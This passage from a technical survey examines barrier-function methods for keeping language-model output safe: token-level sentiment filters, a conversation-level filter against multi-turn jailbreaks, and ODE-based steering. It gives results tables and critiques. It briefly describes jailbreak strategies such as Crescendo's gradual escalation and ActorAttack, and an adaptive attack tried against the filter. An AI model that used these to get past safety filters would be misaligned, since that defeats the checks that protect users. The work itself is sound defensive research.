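The experiments test whether the filter can keep text positive in tone, not whether it can prevent harm. The language model is Llama 3 8B, and the classifier is a RoBERTa model for tweet sentiment, which estimates the probabilities that a text is positive, neutral or negative. The score h is the positive probability minus the larger of the other two. A text rated 60% positive, 30% neutral and 10% negative scores 0.3. Neutral text usually scores below zero, so the filter treats an ordinary factual sentence as undesirable.

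In 2024, Miyaoka and Inoue generated 100 continuations of the prompt "Everyone says you will be a good researcher in the future, but", each up to 30 tokens long. The blocklist rejected an average of about 210 candidates per continuation, while the barrier condition rejected 138 with ρ = 0.2 and 162 with ρ = 0.7. They concluded that the barrier reaches the goal with fewer interventions.

The barrier condition can reject fewer tokens in total only because the two filters lead to different texts. At any given text with a positive score, a larger ρ rejects every token that the blocklist rejects, and possibly more. But under the blocklist, the chosen tokens often left the score just above zero, where many of the next candidates would make it negative. The barrier condition kept the score further above zero, so fewer candidates were rejected later.

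The 2025 experiment used 50 prompts, each the first five tokens of a Reddit post. A separate language model, GPT-5-mini, rated how natural and positive the continuations were on a scale the table shows as 0 to 1.

| ρ | Rejected tokens per text | Naturalness | Positiveness | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 0.375 | 0.242 | 0.114 |
| 0 (blocklist) | 368 | 0.358 | 0.368 | 0.141 |
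| 0.2 | 299 | 0.333 | 0.356 | 0.135 |
| 0.4 | 469 | 0.364 | 0.363 | 0.137 |
| 0.6 | 335 | 0.347 | 0.350 | 0.135 |
| 0.8 | 575 | 0.327 | 0.385 | 0.140 |
| 1 | about 10,500 | 0.324 | 0.660 | 0.548 |

Miyaoka and Inoue recommend setting ρ between 0 and 1 rather than at 1, which they call equivalent to the blocklist. By their own inequality, however, the blocklist corresponds to ρ = 0, and the barrier has little or no advantage over it. At ρ = 0.4, naturalness is 0.006 higher and positiveness 0.005 lower than with the blocklist, and 27% more tokens are rejected. Settings of 0.2 and 0.6 reject fewer tokens than the blocklist but do worse on both ratings. The numbers also vary irregularly as ρ increases, which suggests that 50 prompts are too few to detect small differences. The 2024 result may therefore be specific to its one prompt, which ends in "but" and so makes a negative continuation more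 likely.

The number of rejected tokens is also a poor measure of intervention. Rejecting a thousand tokens with a combined probability of 0.1% changes the distribution far less than rejecting one token with a probability of 60%. The average of ln(1/Z) would measure the quantity minimised in the theorem, but neither paper reports it.

Even the gain over the unfiltered model is hard to measure, because Miyaoka and Inoue selected prompts whose first five tokens scored positive but whose unfiltered continuation scored negative. As with LiSeCo's test prompts, a second unfiltered continuation might also have been more positive.

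### The cost of scoring candidates

Applying the rule exactly would require running the classifier once for every token in the vocabulary, which for Llama 3 means about 128,000 runs per generated token. Miyaoka and Inoue instead test candidates from most to least probable and stop when 30 have passed. The result is not exactly the distribution in the theorem, because it also leaves out less probable tokens that would have passed.

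With this shortcut, the filter increased the time per token by 0.02 to 0.03 seconds, or about 18% to 24%, for every ρ up to 0.8. 宮岡 and 井上 measured a similar increase of 21% with ρ = 0.4. At ρ = 1, each token took almost five times as long as it did without the filter. If each text ran to the full 30 tokens, the filter rejected about 350 candidates for every token it chose, compared with about 12 for the blocklist.

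These times depend on a small classifier and short texts. A classifier that can recognise dangerous chemistry or a disguised jailbreak may need to be much larger, and it would have to reread a long answer for each of 30 or more candidate tokens, although software can reuse some of the computation. BarrierSteer needs only one check per token, because it corrects the hidden state before the model computes any probabilities. Miyaoka and Inoue suggest a lighter classifier, since the filter mainly needs the sign of the score to be right. The sign is enough for the blocklist, but when ρ is above zero the filter also compares the sizes of two scores.

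### When no candidate passes

For h to be a control barrier function, every desirable text must have at least one next token that passes the filter. Neither paper proves this for the sentiment classifier, and it becomes less plausible as ρ increases. In the example, choosing "moving" raises the score to 0.6. With ρ = 1, the next token must then score at least 0.6. If the four most likely candidates score 0.55, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2, the filter rejects them all and has to search further down the list.

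The published algorithm continues this search until 30 tokens have passed, so it never stops if the vocabulary contains fewer than 30 that do. If the search ended with no allowed tokens, Z would be zero and the filter could not renormalise. Miyaoka and Inoue mention relaxing the condition so that it only has to hold with some probability below one. This gives up the guarantee and still doesn't help if the allowed set is empty, because there is then no passing token to give probability to.

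The text can get worse well before the allowed set is empty, and a high classifier score doesn't guarantee a sensible sentence. At ρ = 1, one continuation of "I agree with you on" ended in a string of hashtags, including "#lovely", "#fun" and the meaningless "#eaa". The filter had probably rejected most natural continuations, leaving unlikely tokens that the tweet classifier scores highly.

A practical system needs a rule for such cases. It could end the answer, lower ρ for one step, or delete some tokens and try again. *CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) combines a guard model with a buffer of recent tokens that the system can roll back. The guard model monitors the text during generation and does not have to score every candidate. *RBCBF* (2026) estimates how risk builds up over the text to decide how far to roll back, then corrects the next-token probabilities from there. Rolling back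 also helps when a token that passes leads to a dead end several tokens later.

### What the guarantee covers

If the starting text has a score of zero or more and the filter always finds a token that passes, the score never becomes negative. This guarantee is more direct than BarrierSteer's because the filter computes the score of each possible next text exactly, so it needs no gradient and makes no error from taking a finite step. The random draw doesn't weaken the guarantee, because every token the system could draw has already passed.

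The score can still come very close to zero. With ρ = 0.4, it can fall from 0.5 to about 0.005 in five tokens. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) criticises existing barrier filters for this, because text so close to the boundary has little protection against classifier errors. CBF-LLM could address this simply by requiring a score of at least, say, 0.2 at every step, though this would leave fewer tokens to choose from.

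The guarantee also depends on the classifier's accuracy. 宮岡 and 井上 report that the share of non-positive texts fell from 65% to zero in a test with 100 prompts, but the classifier that controlled the filter also decided which texts counted as positive. GPT-5-mini's ratings in the 2025 experiment are a more independent check. They rose from 0.242 without a filter to about 0.36 for most settings, a much smaller improvement than one would expect from a fall from 65% to zero. In 2024, one continuation passed the blocklist at every token even though it included the words "the world is too great and your work is too tiny", which a person would hardly call positive.

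Unfinished text is even harder to classify. The RoBERTa model was trained on complete texts, and Miyaoka and Inoue warn that it may misjudge a fragment such as "It is a". A token can also be part of a word, so the text may break off at "The film was un". The next token could complete "unforgettable" or "unwatchable", so any score for the fragment is a guess.

Requiring a good score at every token also rules out texts that only become desirable at the end, such as Miyaoka and Inoue's example, "You are clumsy, but you have high aspirations!" A safety filter could similarly reject an answer that describes a dangerous practice in order to warn against it. To reduce this problem, Miyaoka and Inoue also test a version that scores the text only after each block of several tokens. Their experiment used three-token blocks, so the example would still be scored after "clumsy" and before "aspirations".

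## A barrier across the turns of a conversation

BarrierSteer and CBF-LLM check an answer token by token, but in a multi-turn jailbreak, a user can collect harmful information over several answers that each look harmless. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) reports that human attackers who could spread a request over several messages succeeded more than 70% of the time. The reported success rates of automated, single-message attacks against the same defences were in the single digits.

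*Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks* (Hu, Robey and Liu, 2025) places the barrier at the level of the conversation, treating each turn (a user's message and the model's reply) as one time step. Its neural barrier function (NBF) uses the new message and a summary of the earlier ones to predict whether the reply will be harmful. If so, a filter blocks the message. The method doesn't use the language model's hidden states, so it also works with models available only through an online interface.

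### The dialogue state

A ready-made embedding model turns each message and each reply into a list of 768 numbers that reflects its meaning. Let uₖ be the list for the user's message at turn k, and zₖ the list for the reply. Two small neural networks, f and g, then describe the conversation:

xₖ = f(xₖ₋₁, uₖ), zₖ ≈ g(xₖ, uₖ), x₀ = 0

Here xₖ is the dialogue state, which also has 768 numbers. Hu and colleagues call it a hidden state, but it is not a vector inside the language model. Nobody specifies what it should contain. Training minimises the error in predicting the replies,

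L_dyn = average over dialogues of Σₖ ‖zₖ − g(xₖ, uₖ)‖²

so the state has to retain whatever in the earlier messages helps to predict the next reply. The user's message plays the part of the control input. In the methods described so far the defender chose the input, but here a possible attacker chooses it and the defender can only veto it.

The dialogue state depends only on the user's messages. Replies are used as targets during training, but the model's actual reply does not enter the update. Two conversations with the same user messages therefore have the same state, even if the model refuses at turn 3 in one and answers fully in the other. Users usually react to a refusal, so their next message carries some of the missing information, but the filter has no direct record of what the model has already disclosed. *One Turn Too Late*, a later paper on the same problem, checks the candidate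 reply instead. It looks for the earliest turn at which delivering that reply would complete what the user needs to cause harm.

### Predicting a harmful reply

To obtain labels, Hu and colleagues had GPT-4o score every turn of their recorded dialogues from 1 to 5, with only 5 counting as unsafe. A third network estimates the probability p of each score before the model has replied. The safety predictor is

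h(xₖ₋₁, uₖ) = p(5) − max(p(1), p(2), p(3), p(4))

Negative values of h are safe and positive values are unsafe, the reverse of the convention used so far. Suppose the probabilities of scores 1 to 5 are 0.2, 0.2, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.3. Then h is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, so the message counts as unsafe even though the network assigns a 70% probability to a safe reply. The predictor is therefore conservative when the probability of a safe reply is spread over several scores.

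The barrier function takes the worst case over everything the user might say next:

φₖ(x) = max h(x, u) + η, over all u in Uₖ₋₁

The set Uₖ₋₁ contains the embeddings of all reasonable messages at this point in the conversation, and η is a safety margin of zero or more. The learned safe set consists of the states where φₖ is negative. If there are three possible messages, with h values of −0.6, −0.2 and 0.1, the state is unsafe whichever message the user sends.

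Nobody can search through all reasonable messages, and the filter in use doesn't try. It evaluates only the message that the user actually sent and blocks it if

h(xₖ₋₁, uₖ) + η ≥ 0

In the example, with η = 0, the filter would pass the first two messages and block the third. This rule is sensible because the system can refuse at any turn, whereas a car can get too close to a wall to brake in time. But the filter only passes or blocks messages, so "steering" overstates what it does.

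### The training losses

Hu and colleagues train all the networks together on a weighted sum:

L = L_dyn + L_CE + 100 L_SS + 100 L_SI

L_CE is the standard cross-entropy loss for predicting GPT-4o's scores. The safe set loss L_SS is the average over all turns of

sₖ [h(xₖ₋₁, uₖ) + η]₊

where sₖ is 1 for safe turns and −1 for unsafe ones. It penalises the predictor for flagging a safe turn and rewards it for flagging an unsafe one. (The printed formula takes sₖ from the predicted score. With η = 0, the value used in training, the loss could then never be positive, but the published training curves are, so the formula presumably means GPT-4o's score.)

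The safety invariance loss L_SI is the average of

[h(f(xₖ₋₁, uₖ), uₖ₊₁) + η]₊

over all but the last κ turns of each dialogue, with κ = 3 by default. Here the worst next message is supposed to come in. Hu and colleagues assume that an attack always sends the most dangerous message available, so that the recorded next message can stand in for the maximum. But f(xₖ₋₁, uₖ) is simply xₖ, so the term is the predictor's value one turn later in the same recorded dialogue, and training tries no alternative message.

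Adding the term cut the success rate of one attack on GPT-3.5-turbo from 38.5% to 13.5%. This is surprising because the term also penalises only high values, which teaches the predictor to pass the early messages of an attack and should reduce false alarms rather than improve detection. The rate was 44.5% with κ = 2 and 19.5% with κ = 4. Such large differences suggest that the filter is sensitive to details of its training. Hu and colleagues do not know the right κ and chose it by experiment.

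### What "invariant safety" means

Hu and colleagues call a model invariantly safe if there is a set of acceptable replies with the following property: whenever all replies so far belong to the set, the next one does too, for every reasonable message the user could send. The set leaves out replies that are harmless in themselves but would allow some next message to obtain a harmful one. Their theorem says that a model is invariantly safe over a conversation if two conditions hold at every turn k:

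φₖ(xₖ₋₁) < 0, and φₖ₊₁(f(xₖ₋₁, u)) < 0 for every u in Uₖ₋₁

No reasonable message may produce a positive prediction now, and none may do so at the next turn, whatever the user sends in between.

Unlike the theorems for LiSeCo and BarrierSteer, this one is about the text of the replies, but only under several assumptions. The proof infers that a reply is safe from the safe score the predictor gives the message. This inference is valid only if the predictor makes no mistakes on any reasonable message and GPT-4o's scores are right. The theorem also assumes that f gives the correct next state, that the embeddings preserve every relevant detail of the messages, and that the set of reasonable messages includes whatever a user may send. Without these assumptions, the theorem concerns only predicted scores. The filter already offers the same assurance about those scores, because it blocks every message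 whose score is too high.

A corollary connects the theorem to the training data, and its proof has a gap. Suppose an attacker can send A or B now and C or D at the next turn, and the predictor's values at the next turn are these:

| | Then C | Then D |
|---|---|---|
| First A | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| First B | −0.6 | 0.3 |

A recorded dialogue containing A and then C can satisfy the corollary's assumption that each message is the worst choice given the other, because changing either one alone lowers the value. The corollary concludes that every pair is safe, but a planned attack can change both messages to B and then D, which is unsafe.

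### Attack success and its price

The training data are 5,327 conversations between four automated attack methods and GPT-3.5-turbo, and 2,254 of them ended in a successful jailbreak. The tests use 200 requests from HarmBench and three of the four methods. ActorAttack approaches its goal through related people or things, Crescendo escalates gradually, and Opposite-day asks for the reverse of something harmless. After a block, the attacker could try another message, up to a default limit of eight turns. The table shows results without and with the filter at η = 0.001. The first three columns give attack success rates in per cent. MTBench rates helpfulness in two-turn conversations from 1 to 10, and the last column gives the percentage of XSTest's harmless prompts that were refused.

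| Model | ActorAttack | Crescendo | Opposite-day | MTBench | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 58.5 → 4.0 | 56.0 → 23.5 | 78.5 → 37.5 | 8.00 → 7.59 | 7.8 → 7.8 |
| GPT-4o | 60.0 → 3.5 | 56.5 → 26.0 | 72.5 → 32.5 | 9.35 → 8.77 | 0.4 → 2.6 |
| o1 | 51.0 → 9.0 | 44.5 → 28.0 | 53.0 → 21.0 | 9.22 → 8.83 | 3.9 → 5.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0 → 4.0 | 21.5 → 12.0 | 9.5 → 4.5 | 9.14 → 8.61 | 5.2 → 7.4 |
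| Llama-3-8B | 42.5 → 4.0 | 45.0 → 18.0 | 40.5 → 15.0 | 7.96 → 7.42 | 7.8 → 9.6 |
| Phi-4 | 40.5 → 1.5 | 38.0 → 15.5 | 33.0 → 12.0 | 8.23 → 7.76 | 8.7 → 10.0 |

The revised version of the paper, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in February 2026, adds two newer models. On GPT-5, ActorAttack's success rate fell from 35.5% to 4.0%, while XSTest refusals rose from 5.2% to 12.2%. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, Crescendo's success rate fell only from 37% to 30%.

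The filter looks worse on MMLU. At η = 0.001, GPT-4o's score fell from 87.0 to 62.7 and Llama's from 66.0 to 46.7. A blocked question counts as wrong, so the filter must have blocked more than a quarter of the questions that these models would have answered correctly. At η = 0, GPT-4o lost only two points, but Crescendo still succeeded 48.5% of the time, compared with 56.5% without a filter. Hu and colleagues recommend η = 0.0005 as a compromise. At the nearest settings they tested on MMLU, 0.0004 and 0.0006, Llama lost about 6 and 10 points.

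Such a small change in η matters because many predictions lie just below zero. In one published attack conversation, the values at the third and fourth turns were −0.0010 and −0.0011, and the harmful request at the sixth turn scored 0.0002. The predictions probably lie so close to zero because the losses stop pushing a safe example down once its value reaches zero. The training data also contain only attack conversations, so exam questions are unfamiliar. XSTest may miss the problem because its prompts sound dangerous, which makes them more similar to the attack messages than exam questions are.

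On Llama, Hu and colleagues compared the filter with fine-tuning the model to refuse the training attacks. At η = 0, fine-tuning gave lower attack success rates than the filter on ActorAttack (7.0% against 12.0%) and Crescendo (26.5% against 36.0%), but a higher rate on Opposite-day (44.0% against 31.0%). At η = 0.001, the filter gave lower rates on all three attacks, but the fine-tuned model scored almost 17 points higher on MMLU, at 63.3. Instructing the model to behave safely through a system prompt left success rates of 28% to 33.5%, which were higher than with fine-tuning on two of the three attacks.

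### Recorded dialogues and future users

The dynamics and the predictor come from conversations with GPT-3.5-turbo, but the filter reduced attack success on every other model in the table. Its decision depends only on the user's messages, so it applies the same function for every model, and it works as long as the messages resemble those in the training data.

To test the filter on unfamiliar attacks, Hu and colleagues left ActorAttack and Opposite-day out of training. On Llama, the filter still reduced ActorAttack's success rate from 42.5% to 17.5% and Opposite-day's from 40.5% to 15.0%. Fine-tuning that also excluded both attacks gave 18.0% and 21.0%. The filter also helped against human-written jailbreak conversations condensed into single messages, reducing their success rate on GPT-4o from 76.7% to 20.1%, though a single message does not test the turn-level dynamics.

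Other groups have since obtained mixed results. On the attack collection *MultiBreak* (2026), the filter reduced the attack success rate from 71.0% to 19.4% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 62.1% to 24.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. *TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) tested the filter on Llama-3.1-8B against seven kinds of multi-turn attack, and the average success rate fell only from 74.9% to 50.6%. ActorAttack and ICON, which surrounds a request with an authoritative context, each succeeded 7.5% of the time, but three other attacks still succeeded 74% to 87% of the time. A larger η would probably have lowered these rates and blocked more harmless questions. *D-Judge* (2026) used the filter as one of several baselines against five attacks. The best baseline, a guard model, left an average success rate of 40.4%, so the barrier filter did no better than that. Both TRACE and D-Judge propose rival defences,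 so their creators have an interest in weak baselines.

Unfamiliar attack methods alone don't explain the filter's failures in Miah and colleagues' test. Crescendo was in the training data and still succeeded 60% of the time, while ICON was not and almost never succeeded. The same attack method can produce different conversations when another model writes the messages or when the target answers differently. The filter also changes the conversation, because a blocked attacker will try something else. The training dialogues were recorded without the filter, so they don't show how attackers respond to blocks.

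Hu and colleagues tested their filter against what they call an adaptive attack. At each turn, Crescendo generated three candidate messages and sent the one with the highest barrier value. The success rate against the filtered GPT-3.5-turbo rose only from 43.0% to 43.5%. But the filter is most likely to block the message with the highest value, and an attacker trying to get past it would send the one with the lowest, so the experiment is weak evidence about evasion. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes known attack strategies and that stronger ones could circumvent it.

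## Steering described by differential equations

The systems described so far change in discrete steps, such as layers, tokens or turns. The classical theorems about control barrier functions apply to states that change continuously, and two papers keep that setting. ODESteer treats the correction of a single hidden state as a smooth path, while *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* treats the passage of text through the model's layers as a smooth flow. Both use an ordinary differential equation (ODE), which gives the velocity of a state at every point it may reach.

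### Adding a vector as one step along a path

Most steering methods change a hidden state h by adding a vector once:

h_new = h + T v(h)

Here v(h) is the steering vector, which may depend on h, and T is the strength of the push. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ODESteer*, interpret this formula as a crude solution of the equation

dh/dt = v(h)

The Euler method is the simplest way to solve such an equation on a computer. It computes the velocity at the current point, moves in a straight line at that velocity for a short time, and repeats. Adding the steering vector once is equivalent to taking a single Euler step from time 0 to T.

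The time t in this equation measures how far the correction has progressed while the language model is paused at one layer and one token position. It does not count layers or tokens. At time T the next layer receives the corrected state, and t restarts from zero at the next token.

Taking several steps helps only if v changes from place to place, because ten steps of T/10 along a constant v end at the same point as one step of T.

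### A barrier made from two densities

To choose v, Zhao and colleagues start from examples of desired and undesired text, such as true and false answers. Let p₊(h) be the density of desired hidden states around h, and p₋(h) the density of undesired ones. The barrier function is the log-density ratio:

b(h) = ln( p₊(h) / p₋(h) )

The barrier function b is positive where desired hidden states are more common than undesired ones, so the learned safe set contains the hidden states that look more like the desired examples. The steering direction is the gradient of b.

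Two older methods are special cases. If both groups follow isotropic Gaussian distributions with equal variance, the gradient of b is the difference between their means, which is the usual fixed steering vector. If a linear probe estimates the ratio, the gradient is the probe's weight vector. Each gradient is constant across hidden states, so smaller steps would not improve either method.

ODESteer obtains a changing direction by letting the probe use products of pairs of entries in the hidden state. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers has about 8.4 million such products, too many to use directly, so a random compression technique called Polynomial Count Sketch summarises them in 8,000 features φ(h). A logistic regression, the same kind of classifier as a linear probe, then learns weights w and an offset c for these features, and the estimate is

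b(h) = w·φ(h) + c + ln(N₋/N₊)

where N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of desired and undesired training examples. The last term corrects for unequal numbers. With 200 desired and 100 undesired examples, the classifier gives odds of 2 to 1 wherever the two densities are equal. The logarithm of 2 is 0.69, the correction is ln(100/200) = −0.69, and the estimate is zero, as it should be.

Zhao and colleagues scale the gradient to length one and take ten Euler steps of length T/10, where T is the total length of the path. They set T to between 3 and 4 for Mistral-7B, 4 and 6 for Llama-3.1-8B, and 20 and 23 for Falcon-7B. The method rescales each hidden state to length one before computing its features, so the features depend only on the hidden state's direction. The differences in T may therefore reflect only how long each model's hidden states are.

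### One large step and ten small ones

Suppose a hidden state has two entries, x and y, and the estimated barrier is b = x − y². Such a barrier arises when desired states have a higher average x than undesired ones and vary less in y. The starting point is (0, 2), where b is −4, and the path length T is 4.

The gradient is (1, −2y). At the starting point it equals (1, −4), or (0.24, −0.97) after scaling to length one. The table compares a single step of length 4 with four steps of length 1, with the gradient recomputed before each one.

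| | x | y | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 2 | −4 |
| One step of length 4 | 0.97 | −1.88 | −2.57 |
| First small step | 0.24 | 1.03 | −0.82 |
| Second small step | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.66 |
| Third small step | 1.65 | −0.12 | 1.63 |
| Fourth small step | 2.62 | 0.11 | 2.61 |

The large step crosses the desired region and ends on the other side, where the barrier value is still negative. A single step of length 5 would lower the barrier value to about −6.9. The small steps move mostly downwards at first, then turn right once y is near zero and stay in the region.

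A single step of length 2 would also have worked, ending at a barrier value of 0.48. Overshooting therefore results partly from a poor choice of T, and small steps make that choice less critical.

One weakness of ODESteer is that it has no stopping rule. In the example, the state is already in the desired region after the second step, where a safety filter would stop, but ODESteer keeps moving it. It moves every hidden state along a path of length T, including those that started in the desired region. LiSeCo adapts the length of its correction to the hidden state, but it always pushes along the same line, whereas ODESteer adapts the direction.

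Continuing past the boundary can do harm, because a hidden state with a high ratio isn't necessarily typical of desired text. In the example, b keeps growing with x, even far from all the training data, where both densities are close to zero. This may be why Zhao and colleagues found that the text deteriorates when T is too large.

### Gains on three benchmarks

The main tests compared ODESteer with eight other steering methods, all applied at the same layer, on the base versions of Falcon-7B, Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The helpfulness score on UltraFeedback is the share of prompts for which a reward model (a model trained to predict human preferences) scored the steered answer above the original. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and its score is the share of true answers multiplied by the share of informative ones. For RealToxicityPrompts, each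 model continued 500 toxic prompts, and an automatic service rated the toxicity of each continuation from 0 to 1. Each cell shows the results for the original model, the best of the eight other methods, and ODESteer.

| Model | UltraFeedback win rate (%) | TruthfulQA (%) | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 50.0 / 52.8 / 56.3 | 29.0 / 37.2 / 42.2 | 0.257 / 0.193 / 0.188 |
| Mistral-7B | 50.0 / 54.6 / 56.1 | 39.3 / 50.4 / 59.9 | 0.215 / 0.127 / 0.109 |
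| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.0 / 56.3 / 58.2 | 45.0 / 57.0 / 63.2 | 0.226 / 0.155 / 0.116 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.0 / 51.5 / 54.5 | 65.9 / 68.6 / 70.7 | 0.194 / 0.156 / 0.121 |

Zhao and colleagues summarise these results as improvements of 5.7% on TruthfulQA, 2.5% on UltraFeedback and 2.4% on RealToxicityPrompts. These figures match ODESteer's average lead, in percentage points, over the best other method on each model (counting 0.01 of toxicity as one point). The comparison is demanding because the best other method varies by model and benchmark. The evidence is weakest for helpfulness, measured on UltraFeedback. A win rate over 500 prompts has a standard error of about 2 points, or a little over 1 when averaged over three independent runs, so the leads of 1.5 points on Mistral and 1.9 on Llama could be chance.

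The ten steps slowed generation by 7% to 9% on the three models timed, from about 115 to 107 tokens per second on Llama. Perplexity on the toxicity test rose by 2% to 14%. With the truthfulness correction, Llama's MMLU score fell from 61.8% to 60.9%.

None of these tests involved jailbreaks, so they show that ODESteer can shift a model's ordinary behaviour but not that it can withstand an attacker.

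### Most of the gain comes from the curved barrier

Zhao and colleagues also tested a version of ODESteer that uses the same curved barrier but takes only one step. On Llama, steering with a linear probe scored 54.4% on TruthfulQA, the one-step version scored 62.1%, and the full method scored 63.2%. On Llama, Falcon and Mistral, the one-step version achieved more than four fifths of the full method's improvement over the linear probe and beat every method in the table except the full one.

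A more accurate solver, which evaluates the direction four times per step, added at most 0.6 points. The barriers learned in practice therefore seem to curve much more gently than the one in the example, and choosing a direction once for each hidden state works nearly as well as changing it along the way. Zhao and colleagues held T fixed when they tested how many steps are needed, so a shorter single step might have closed part of the remaining gap.

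The choice of T seems to matter more than the number of steps. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026), which proposes a rival method, includes a test of ODESteer at T = 1 and over the ranges given above. On Mistral and Llama, larger values of T greatly lowered the UltraFeedback win rate, whereas plain addition of the difference in averages was more stable and often improved.

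### What ODESteer's equation covers

According to the proposition behind ODESteer, a state whose barrier value always rises will eventually enter the desired region and stay there. Zhao and colleagues show that the value rises at almost every point, because its rate of change along the path is the length of the gradient. But, as with the discrete barrier condition, a rising value can approach zero without ever reaching it. The value also stops rising at the peaks of b, where the gradient vanishes. An uphill path leads to these peaks, and a peak can lie below zero. Even a path that would eventually reach the region may not get there by time T. In a plot of 100 undesired hidden states from TruthfulQA, the barrier value rose all the way along the path.

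The equation describes only the correction. Using finite steps introduces a small error, which the designer can reduce by taking more steps. A larger problem is that the equation omits what happens after time T, in the later layers and at the next token, whose hidden state may again be on the undesired side. Forward invariance therefore holds only along the path within one correction and doesn't carry over from one token to the next.

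### Tokens as points moving through the layers

In *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue*, Silvestre, Rodríguez Abella and Tabuada (2025) apply the differential equation to the transformer itself. They treat depth as time, so the text enters the transformer at time zero and leaves it after the last layer. A text of k tokens has k hidden states, represented as points h₁ to h_k, one for each token position. A transformer rescales its hidden states after each layer, and they represent this by keeping every point on the surface of an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere.

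Two forces move each point. Attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different positions, pulls on it according to where the other points are. The feed-forward part of the layer moves it according to its own position. If each layer changes the points only slightly, the layers blur into a continuous flow. With a single attention head, the equation for every position i except the first is

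dhᵢ/dt = Πᵢ [ Σⱼ mᵢⱼ U hⱼ + F(hᵢ) ]

The weight mᵢⱼ is the attention weight from position i to position j, and it is proportional to exp(hᵢ·P hⱼ). P and U are matrices of trained parameters that may change with depth. F is the feed-forward part, which earlier continuous models left out, and Πᵢ removes any motion that would take the point off the surface.

The first token is an extra one placed before the prompt, and the controller sets its motion directly:

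dh₁/dt = Π₁ u

This resembles adding a fixed safety instruction before the prompt, except that the prefix is a single vector that can change at every depth.

### Why the first token is enough

The barrier depends only on the last position, because the model predicts the next token from it. With s(h_k) as a classifier's toxicity score and s_max as the highest acceptable value, the barrier is

b = s_max − s(h_k)

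The input u has no immediate effect on b. It changes the velocity of the first point, the first point's position changes the velocity of the last point, and the toxicity score changes only after that. A driver approaching an obstacle has the same difficulty, because the brakes change the car's speed at once but its distance to the obstacle only later.

Control theory handles this delay with a second barrier built from the first:

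b₁ = db/dt + α b

The controller now keeps b₁ from becoming negative by enforcing the usual condition, db₁/dt ≥ −α₁ b₁. As long as b₁ is non-negative, the ordinary barrier condition db/dt ≥ −α b holds, so b stays non-negative too, provided both start that way. In the earlier example, where the cart is 2 metres from the wall and α = 1, approaching at 1 metre per second gives b₁ = −1 + 2 = 1. At 3 metres per second b₁ is −1, so the guarantee does not apply, even though the cart has not reached the wall.

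Silvestre and colleagues show that the input contributes

−∇s(h_k) · M Π₁u

to db₁/dt, where the matrix M describes how the last point's velocity responds when the first point moves. If M can produce a change of velocity in every direction along the surface, and ∇s is not zero, some input makes this term as large as necessary. Where ∇s is zero the input has no effect, so the theorem requires such points to lie well inside the safe set. There b₁ is positive, and a sufficiently large α₁ makes the condition hold without any control.

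The "mild assumptions" on the classifier are thus that its score varies smoothly and is not flat at or just beyond the edge of the safe set. The proof holds for any score that meets these conditions, whether or not it measures toxicity. This makes the theorem general, but it also means the theorem provides no evidence that the resulting text is safe.

The theorem also places no limit on the size of the input. With one attention head, M is proportional to the last position's attention weight on the first. If that weight is 0.001 instead of 0.1, the input must be about 100 times as large, other things being equal.

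### "Almost every" choice of parameters

Whether M can produce every direction depends on the trained parameters. Silvestre and colleagues prove that, at any given state, it can for almost every choice of P and U. M can produce every direction whenever a certain determinant is non-zero, and the determinant is non-zero when P = 0 and U is the identity matrix. For functions of this kind, one non-zero value is enough to show that the failures have zero volume in the space of parameters, so parameters drawn at random would fail with probability zero.

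The paper's main corollary requires more, because the property must hold at every state in the region for the same parameters. Suppose the determinant were p − x, for one parameter p and a state x between 0 and 1. At each state the property fails for only one value of p, but for every p between 0 and 1 it fails at some state. Singh and colleagues, who use the same model of the transformer, note that the result covers only one state at a time. They conclude that relying on the guarantee requires checking the condition for the particular trained model, over all the states it may pass through.

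### From the continuous model to a real transformer

Silvestre and colleagues report no experiments and leave the design of the controller to future work. Singh and colleagues simulated a controller based on the theorem, but their "transformer" had two tokens moving on a circle, and their score measured the distance from a fixed safe direction. The barrier value never became negative in 150 runs, but in half of them it fell to 0.08 or less, on a scale with a maximum of 0.5.

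Singh and colleagues designed their own controller to keep the value above a margin of 0.1, and in half of its runs the value never fell below 0.34. But in two of the 150 runs (1.3%), the value fell below the margin, which the theory rules out. They suspect that the cause is the simulation's finite time steps, a problem also seen with BarrierSteer's single step. The layers of a real model divide time much more coarsely. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, so a controller could act only 32 times per token, and the barrier could change sign between actions.

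The choice of the next token is harder to describe with a differential equation. The classifier is supposed to score the text with the predicted next token added, but a tiny change in the last hidden state can switch the prediction from one word to another. If the score jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 at the switch, it is not smooth, and any smooth approximation must be wrong by at least 0.4 somewhere near the switch. Singh and colleagues allow for such an approximation only if the safety margin is larger than its greatest error. When the language model draws tokens at random, one hidden state can lead to different words, and the score for the most likely word does not apply to the others. Soatto and colleagues include a noise term for this random draw in their chatbot model.

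The flow also ends after each token. The model appends the new token and starts again with a longer text, and both b and b₁ must be non-negative in the new starting state. The theorem does not ensure this, because forward invariance applies only to a single pass through the layers.

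## Correcting one step at a time or looking ahead

LiSeCo, SaP, BarrierSteer and CBF-LLM correct one step at a time, without calculating what will happen several tokens later. A text can pass their checks at every step and still reach a point from which every natural continuation is harmful. Several other systems therefore estimate what will follow before correcting.

### Safe steps that lead to a dead end

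Suppose a model is completing the sentence "My neighbour is" and adds a short phrase at each step. A classifier gives polite text a positive score and insulting text a negative one. The scores are invented.

| First phrase | Probability | Score | Second phrase | Probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a complete and utter | 0.70 | 0.2 | idiot | 0.60 | −0.8 |
| | | | disgrace | 0.39 | −0.6 |
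| | | | teapot | 0.01 | 0.3 |
| not easy to | 0.30 | 0.1 | live next to | 0.80 | 0.2 |
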